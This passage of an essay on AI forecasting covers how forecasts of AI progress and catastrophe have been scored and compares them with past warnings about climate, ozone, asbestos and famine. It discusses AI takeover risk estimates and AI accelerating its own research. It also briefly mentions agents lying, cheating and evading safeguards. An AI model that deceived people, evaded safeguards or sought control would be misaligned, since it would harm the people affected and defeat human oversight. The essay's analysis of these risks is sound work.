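| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.4 |
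| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 9 |

Respondents predicted results on tests of AI ability well but real-world effects badly, underestimating revenue and greatly overestimating public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the question, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold from the correct figure. As in the tournament, beliefs about the long run were hardly related to accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

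The expert panel has underestimated the pace of progress on the same kind of question. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and finds the longest ones that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the panel's median expert forecast 3.4 hours and its median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

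Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in 2025, scored his own forecasts along with other people's. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI researchers somewhat less, while company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. He estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. He also finds that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

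### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of events from 2025 to the end of 2027, whereas most forecasts give a date for a single event. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and then AI research, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

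The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' single most likely date for human-level AI, not their median. Their median was later because human-level AI could arrive many years later than expected but not many years earlier. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. By publication, the authors' medians were later. They therefore thought it more likely than not that events would happen later than in the scenario, so a modest delay does not count against their own forecasts.

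They have graded the scenario twice. They estimate a pace for each numerical prediction, then average the paces. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading company was worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value around October, taking about six months instead of two, so the pace on this measure was about a third.

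The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and estimated that overall progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5 percent by mid-2025 instead of 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, though the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals instead of the predicted three to nine.

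In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, with 75 percent as a working figure. The increase does not prove that progress had sped up, because the method had also changed, and the new grading dropped the older predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified. The choice of average affects the estimate as much as the months between the gradings. In February the project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the same 15 would already have given 75 percent.

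The scenario was also clearly wrong about China, according to the August grading. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and devotes enormous resources to catching up in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. AI with exceptional hacking skills arrived earlier than the scenario's date of early 2027. By the spring of 2026, Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own.

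Todd, an outside evaluator, calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he checked. But its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, 58% of the roughly $65 billion a year Anthropic was earning by then.

To turn a pace into a date, the authors divide. If the scenario puts an event 24 months after April 2025, in April 2027, a pace of 75 percent gives

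24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months,

or December 2027. At 65 percent it takes 37 months, until May 2028. The delay grows with distance, so an event due after 12 months comes four months late and one due after 24 months comes eight months late.

### How a feedback loop breaks the arithmetic

Dividing by the pace of progress assumes that the pace will stay the same. It won't if AI speeds up AI research, because the pace then depends on how capable AI already is.

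By December 2026, 20 months had passed. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the world had covered 15 of the 24 months before the event was due, leaving nine months of the scenario to go.

- If the pace stays at 75 percent, the remaining nine take 12 months, and the event comes in December 2027.
- If the pace grows by 10 percent each month, they take a little over eight, and it comes in August 2027.
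- If the pace shrinks by 10 percent each month because new ideas get harder to find, the world never covers more than another 7.5 months of the scenario, and the event never comes.

The 10 percent is invented, but forecasters now disagree mainly about the direction of the change. METR's report of November 2026 implies that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this part of the scenario was therefore five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, they had judged that the scenario as a whole was unfolding at three-quarters of its predicted pace.

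In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 figure, which covers all AI progress. Because progress also comes from more computing power, AI must speed up the software part by more than 1.7 times to speed up all progress 1.7 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves:

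1. If AI has doubled the pace of progress and computing power is growing as before, researchers must be finding better methods two to three times as fast.
2. Finding a better method takes both work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done. The amount of work must then have grown four- to ninefold.
3. The easiest improvements get used up sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes still more work, perhaps ten times the original amount.

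Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain, close to her result. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and the result would change a lot if work and computing power did not matter equally.

The third step is why a faster pace does not guarantee runaway progress. If the help from AI stopped growing, progress would slow again. Cotra still considers compounding the reasonable default, since better AI should speed up researchers further.

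The result also depends on where the true speed-up lies in METR's range. The low end is a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI's share of the acceleration were the same there, AI alone would account for 1.2 times, and this part of the scenario would also be behind schedule. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their forecasts with each new piece of evidence. The table shows how Kokotajlo's have changed. "Automated coding" is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers. "Automated research" is the point at which it would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers.

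| Date | Grade of AI 2027 | Kokotajlo's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 65% of predicted pace | Automated coding in 2029 |
| April 2026 | – | Automated coding in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Automated research around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI's speed-up of research five months ahead | Automated research in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April figure, which replaced an earlier figure of late 2029. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the project's forecasting model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November, and the other authors' versions gave even lower chances. By METR's estimate, this then happened. With the new estimate included, the authors' methods give dates for automated research from February 2027 to mid-2028.

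Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but it makes scoring harder. Someone who moves a date from 2027 to 2029 and back can claim to have been right if either year proves correct. A fair score must therefore use the forecast held on a date chosen in advance. The group's forecasts now also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they could not be scored if a treaty or pause did so.

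### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the work of an AI researcher. He based this forecast on extending trends. He expected more computing power and better methods to each make training about 3.2 times as effective every year (half an order of magnitude), or about ten times as effective together.

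In a 2025 audit, Nathan Delisle found that the data roughly supported these rates. Investment in AI has since grown faster than the essay predicted. Aschenbrenner also expected models to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. By mid-2026, the best models scored about 83 percent on GDPval, a test built from professionals' work tasks.

His clearest error was to predict that freely available models would fade because American companies would keep their best methods secret. In mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best American ones and cost a fraction as much. He may have meant only that the very best models would remain private, which they have. But the essay also urged the government to guard the companies' secrets as a lasting national advantage, which is much weaker advice if rivals catch up within months.

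The assessment of Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast changed within months. In March 2026, Jamie Harris put AI revenue at no more than about $60 billion a year, well short of the roughly $100 billion Aschenbrenner had outlined. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers remains open until the end of 2027. His prediction of a US government project to build such AI, which he expected by 2027 or 2028, is also still open.

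### Probabilities of catastrophe

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster said 2.1 percent and the median AI expert 12 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent. Months of debate hardly brought the groups closer.

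Later surveys used different questions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was about 5 percent (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Three-quarters of the AI Digest's respondents put it above 10 percent, but they had chosen to follow a site concerned with fast AI progress.

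The superforecasters might have given low figures because they expected slow progress or because they doubted that even very capable AI would kill people on that scale. Their misses on the olympiad and the other tests should have raised their estimates in the first case, but should matter much less in the second. They do now expect AI to be more important, although a technology can be very important without causing a catastrophe. On the expert panel, superforecasters' most common comparison for AI's likely impact by 2040 changed from a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, in 2025 to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, in 2026.

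The most prominent recent estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

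"High" can't be scored, but Christiano also gave numbers. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) puts his three-year figure near 50 percent if AI companies take no preventive steps. If the same condition applies to both figures, he expects the danger to grow quickly. A steady 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years, so reaching 50 percent would require a risk of about 25 percent in each of the second and third years.

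### Why these probabilities cannot be scored, and what can be

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days is accurate if it rains on about seventy of them. A single day can't show this, because both rain and sunshine are consistent with a 70 percent chance. Forecasts of an AI takeover have the same problem because they concern a single event, and if it happens, there may be nobody left to check them.

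The absence of a takeover will also be weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 50 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a reader trusts both equally. If the three years pass without a takeover, the reader should trust the second forecaster about twice as much as the first (99 ÷ 50). Their confidence in the second would rise only from 50 to 66 percent, even though the two estimates differ fiftyfold.

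Forecasts of the steps towards a catastrophe can help show sooner whether superforecasters or domain experts are more accurate, but mostly if something surprising happens. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

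A useful step also needs an outcome that outsiders can observe, such as METR's task lengths or companies' revenue. Kokotajlo's group defines automated research by which staff a company would rather keep if it had to choose. The company may never face that choice, so someone with inside access will have to judge when automated research arrives. The AI Digest's contest used a measure between these two kinds, asking whether OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping to make weapons such as biological ones. All three ratings rose. Respondents had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, though a company that rates itself may do so leniently.

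Even a perfect record on such steps would leave part of the forecast untested. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Combined with his 10 percent chance of a takeover in that year, this implies that such an AI would take over about 30 percent of the time (10 ÷ 33), if both figures rest on the same assumptions. By the end of 2027, measurements of AI's abilities should show whether the one in three was reasonable, but they will do little to test the 30 percent, which depends on what the AI would try to do and whether people could stop it.

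## What the historical cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI takeover, so people often judge it by how earlier warnings turned out. The table lists the results for nine of those warnings.

| Warning | Mechanism | Magnitude ratio | Main source of timing error | Years to detection | Years to binding action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
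| Global warming, 1956 | Right | 0.7–1.8 (climate sensitivity) | Emissions growth, at first ignored and later overestimated | 45 | 41 |
| West Antarctic collapse, 1978 | Right, but wrong trigger | 1.7 | Growth of CO2 | 36 | 19 |
| Sea level, 1996 | Right except for ice sheets | 0.9 | Faster ice flow left out | Already rising | – |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Right but incomplete | 1.6 (1979 forecast) | Unknown reactions on polar clouds | 11 | 13 |
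| Antibiotic resistance, 1945 | Mostly right | 1.2–5.2 (2014 forecast, provisional) | No dates given | Already seen | 2 (prescriptions), 26 (animal feed) |
| Asbestos disease, 1898 | Right, but missed cancer | 0.85–1.4 (forecasts of 1995 and 2005) | Changing exposure during working lives | 32 | 33 (dust), 101 (full ban) |
| Variant CJD, 1996 | Right | 0.35–760 (range of 2000) | Unknown incubation period | Already seen | Main bans 7–8 years earlier |
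| Mass famine, 1967–68 | Wrong | At least 50 | Better crops left out | Never came | Crop research 24 years earlier |
| World3's collapse, 1972 | Untested | Untested | Probably too small a stock of resources | Not yet | None |

For warming and West Antarctica, binding action means the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' emissions. The dates for asbestos and antibiotics are when Britain acted.

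The scientists had the main mechanism right in seven of the nine cases, but their dates were wrong in both directions. Arrhenius expected warming centuries later than it came, and chemists expected noticeable ozone loss decades later than it came, while the famine forecasts were at least 51 years too early. This record therefore doesn't justify assuming that a new warning predicts disaster too soon.

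### Why some forecasts were accurate

Three explanations seem plausible. Scientists may have measured how the effect depends on the driver, the driver may have been easy to project, or the hazard may have had no threshold beyond which harm suddenly grows much faster. The next table shows how well these explanations fit eight forecasts.

| Forecast | Measured law? | Driver easy to project? | No threshold? | Size within a factor of two? |
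| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warming from doubled CO2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sea level since the 1990s | Partly | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes |
| West Antarctic collapse | No | No | No | Yes, provisionally |
| Global ozone loss (1979) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Antarctic ozone loss | No | No | No | No |
| Mesothelioma deaths | Yes, from older cohorts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variant CJD deaths (2000) | No | Yes | None known | No |
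| Mass famine | No | Yes | No | No |

An explanation fits a forecast if its column has the same answer as the last column for that forecast. Counting "partly" as yes, a measured law fits seven of the eight forecasts, the absence of a threshold fits six, and an easy driver fits three.

Having a driver that is easy to estimate was not enough to make the famine or vCJD forecasts accurate, but it helps more with predicting timing. The main asbestos forecast was off by only about five years, whereas Arrhenius, who worked out the physics of warming but did not foresee how emissions would grow, was off by centuries.

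The effect of having a measured law is harder to separate from the effect of having no threshold, because scientists can measure a smooth process at low levels and extend the curve, while a threshold may lie beyond anything they have measured. Only variant CJD separates the two, since it has no known threshold and the forecast still failed for lack of a law. Neither explanation fits West Antarctica, because Mercer estimated the rise in sea level from what he believed had happened in an earlier warm period and so did not need a law of ice flow. AI forecasts have no similar precedent to draw on, since no earlier society has built machines more capable than people.

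Eight forecasts are weak evidence, especially since five of them concern the atmosphere or the sea. The "no" for a measured law of Antarctic ozone loss also relies on hindsight. In 1980 chemists had measured the reactions they knew about and had reason to think they understood the system. Forecasters can't know that a law they trust is incomplete, though they can know that they have no law at all, as the vCJD forecasters did.

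### How many warnings were false alarms

These nine cases can't show how often warnings are false, because famous cases are a biased sample. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most cases in its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) are "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody acted on them. In a typical case, experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s.

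For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and found none of the replies suitable. The second volume therefore includes a study of false alarms. For that study, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

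- The authorities had suspected a risk and acted on it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
- Scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

To judge the science, they relied on international bodies such as the World Health Organization where possible, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. Here are the totals for the verdicts in their list.

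| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that did not return, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not prevent precaution.

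Critics of Hansen and Tickner say the study's rules produced this result. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated harm. Cox says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, and sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of cause. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that the whole collection was political and that "high confidence" was a subjective judgement. The article also wrongly says that the study treats the MMR question as open. The agency does favour one side of the debate. In its chapter *More or less precaution?*, it blames opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

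Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The 32 unsettled cases matter most, because if all of them proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The count of false alarms is also lower because it includes only cases where a government acted. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it is not counted because no government restricted the vaccine.

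The 88 cases are a sample of warnings that critics called false alarms, so no version of the count gives the share of all warnings that are false. The cases are better evidence of how reliable such accusations are. Critics also listed global warming, ozone depletion and asbestos in schools, so someone who calls a warning a false alarm may well be wrong.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before. President Ford's government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came.

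The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size without doing any harm, the programme was worth its cost at any pandemic risk above about 3.5 percent ($135 million ÷ $3.9 billion). But the vaccine caused some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but officials thought that distributing it would then take too long.

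### The argument from history to AI

The case for applying this record to AI needs roughly five premises:

1. Scientists who warned of slow-building hazards were usually right.
2. The warnings about AI rest on comparable evidence.
3. The driver, which for AI is computing power and research, will keep growing.
4. Waiting for visible harm would mean acting too late.
5. The people giving the warnings are judging the evidence and not promoting their own interests.

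If all five hold, governments should act on the AI warnings before anyone has established the harm.

Some sceptics reject the argument because they draw on different past warnings. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, writes in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including famine, overpopulation and peak oil. His list is as selective as the agency's, since it leaves out ozone and asbestos. Lewis also counts as a failure a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That prediction was close to correct, since a pandemic began within about a year and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years.

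Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, who said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The comparison counts against Yudkowsky only if he has made the same kind of mistake. Ehrlich overlooked crops that breeders had already developed and that India was already buying. An AI forecaster would repeat this error by overlooking a safety method that already works. According to Patel, Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might still succeed, and forecasters could be failing to foresee a solution, as Ehrlich did. But AI companies have no safety method as well tested as the crops that were already being grown in 1968.

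### The missing law from capability to harm

The premise about comparable evidence is the weakest. AI researchers have measured how abilities grow with time, money and computing power, much as climate scientists measured rising CO2, but they have no equivalent of radiative forcing, which links CO2 to warming. Nobody can calculate how much more harm would follow if AI agents could complete tasks twice as long, and people who agree about the pace of progress still disagree greatly about the chance of catastrophe. In this respect, forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble those of famine and variant CJD more than those of warming.

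Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that even people's views on whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. People disagree about whether a mind needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. AI was advancing fast in 2025, but Adams had no mechanism, so his success would be luck, like Wallace Broecker's with his temperature cycles.

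The chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* objects more generally that a forecaster must know what a future invention is to predict its effects, and anyone who knew that could probably start building it. This objection is strong against detailed scenarios but weaker against Turing's general claim that people may lose control of machines more capable than themselves, because that claim does not depend on how the machines work.

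The blog Planned Obsolescence replies to the sceptics that Arrhenius's argument was speculative too, and that scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus on it. The blog argues that the evidence on AI will probably never be as solid as the evidence on greenhouse gases or tobacco, but that scientists could still agree in time because today's models give them so much to test, including thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards.

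AI experts currently disagree about the risk. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 percent, while other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, take the opposite view. It treats the disagreement as a sign of an immature field. Climate science went through a similar stage, when most specialists rejected Arrhenius's theory. In such a field, neither a frightening estimate from a famous researcher nor a confident dismissal deserves much weight.

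Without a law, it is also hard to tell whether a forecast is too high or too low. The famine forecasts were far too high, while the forecasts of ozone loss over Antarctica were far too low. A forecast of AI catastrophe should therefore have a wide range, and the lack of a law is no reason to put the risk near zero.

### A driver that responds to forecasts and money

A warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful may speed up its development by attracting investment, whereas nobody burned more coal because Arrhenius had forecast warming. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe AI will transform the world have a reason to build it before their rivals do. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge similarly argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first.

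The same dependence on money could slow AI development. If companies earned less than investors expect, they would build fewer data centres, and forecasts that extend the present trend would give dates that are too early. The climate forecasters' errors about emissions suggest that such changes are hard to predict.

People could also deliberately slow AI development. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the future of AI is within collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, similarly points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI depends for now on a handful of companies and one or two dozen states. But the essay also notes that AI's benefits are large and its builders are pursuing them, whereas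 nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The small number of companies and states helps only if they can be persuaded to give up some of those benefits. They could stop AI development sooner than they could stop burning coal, but each has a strong reason to let the others stop first.

### Thresholds, real and imagined

The claim that waiting means acting too late depends on whether AI has a threshold. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be one, because AI progress would suddenly begin to speed up further progress. A takeover would be another, because people could no longer correct their mistakes afterward. If harm instead grows steadily as AI becomes more capable, small incidents will come first and people can learn from them.

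*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming a threshold. The climate movement set a goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and many people came to see it as a cliff edge. Science had never supported that, because different parts of the climate have thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. According to the essay, debates about the exact date of human-level AI show the same habit. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, likewise calls the comparison of AI with nuclear war misleading, because a picture of sudden destruction encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison.

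The famine forecasters expected a breaking point that never came, and the ozone chemists failed to predict one that occurred. AI researchers at least know which threshold to look for. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is an early measurement of the feedback Good described, in which AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show how far that feedback will go.

### The interests of forecasters

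In the agency's cases, companies usually played down the hazard. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, find that economic motives often explain this. With AI, company heads are among those giving the warnings.

In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI executives have the same motive when they talk about future catastrophe. Such talk, Kayser-Bril argues, makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control their creations. Kayser-Bril's evidence is that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and none of them observed it. Official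 documents on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the companies' warning.

That timing fits the accusation, but it could also be explained more simply by the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made powerful AI seem much closer. The accusation also can't explain the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good, who had no AI company to protect. It is more plausible for the recent forecasts that give dates, because many of them come from people who work or have worked for AI companies.

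A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the interest of the person giving it. Constantin reports that Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". The gap between Exxon's private projections and its public statements suggests that outsiders would also learn a great deal by comparing what AI companies forecast privately with what they tell the public and investors.

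Campaigners and sceptics have interests too. According to an essay in Asterisk, parts of the climate movement came to treat any talk of uncertainty as denial, although uncertainty had once been a main argument for caution. Marc Andreessen, who has called people worried about AI naive or self-interested, is a major investor in it. Since all sides have interests, we can't tell from their motives whether the warnings are true.

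### What climate and ozone policy can offer

Some writers use the history to decide how to act on the warnings rather than whether to believe them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes for the banned chemicals, and money and technology for poorer countries. AI has no such consensus and no harmless substitute that can do the same things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI is developing faster and countries and companies compete over it more directly.

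A hazard that has no solution today may have one later. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do today, so the technologies that now cut emissions once looked hopeless. But that improvement took about fifty years, and AI forecasters do not expect to have that long.

*Notes from the other existential risk* draws two lessons from climate change that take less time to apply. The first is to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation, such as preparing for floods, as surrender, so it started late in many of the places that needed it most. The essay cites researchers who want society to prepare for dangerous AI in a similar way, because preventing its development becomes harder as more companies learn to build it. The second lesson is to have policies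 and a public movement ready before a disaster. Disasters such as Hurricane Sandy led to too little change for the size of the problem, and a serious AI incident may also achieve little without that preparation.

### Years of warning, then and now

In May 2023, Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and company heads signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. The table adds the delays from past cases to that date to show when delays of the same length would end.

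| Past interval | Years | Counted from 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone warning to US ban on most CFC sprays | 4 | 2027 |
| Ozone warning to the opening of the hole | 6 | 2029 |
| Discovery of mercury poisoning at Minamata, Japan, to the end of the discharge | 12 | 2035 |
| Ozone warning to Montreal Protocol | 13 | 2036 |
| First asbestos report to British dust controls | 33 | 2056 |
| Plass's paper on warming to Kyoto Protocol | 41 | 2064 |
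| Warnings about leaded petrol to start of phase-out | about 50 | about 2073 |

Counting from Wiener's 1960 article would give AI a far longer lead time, already 66 years, but governments could do little with a warning about machines that nobody knew how to build.

The dates forecast for AI are much closer than most of those in the table. In 2023 Time reported that Hinton expected AI to surpass people broadly within five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043, and remarked that even twenty years is short. Christiano's warning covers the three years to November 2029.

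If Christiano is right about the date, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the Montreal Protocol would come about seven years too late. The faster responses came from governments that could act alone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in four years, and Britain banned the feed that spread BSE 20 months after vets identified the disease. For AI, the comparable measures would be national rules and steps by the companies. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal the technology and the companies could no longer slow down safely.

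Acting late would also be worse with AI than it was with ozone, because people might not recover from an AI takeover, while the ozone layer can recover even after a late treaty.

If the forecasts are right about the danger but ten or fifteen years early, a treaty becomes possible, because negotiations that began now and took 13 years would end in 2039. The main risk would then be that governments stop listening once 2029 passes without the predicted harm. Forecast dates such as Daniel Kokotajlo's keep moving, so a rule tied to one of them would soon lose credibility. A rule tied to a measured level of AI ability would apply whenever AI reached that level.

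If the forecasts are wrong altogether, the harm depends on how people responded to them. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms do less lasting damage than ignored warnings, because governments can reverse excessive rules quickly. Food irradiation, their example of a safe technology held back, is the closest case to AI. Holding it back led to food poisoning that irradiation could have prevented, and a long worldwide halt to AI could similarly delay new medicines. Some responses also do harm that can't be reversed, such as the deaths that the Paddocks' advice on food aid would have caused.

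Measures that are cheap and easy to reverse make sense in all three cases. They include independent testing, incident reporting, protecting models against theft, and emergency powers that a government prepares but does not yet use. Like the proposal to store the swine flu vaccine, these measures will be too slow on their own if the danger arrives faster than officials can act. Stronger evidence for a sudden threshold therefore strengthens the case for taking costly measures before it is reached.
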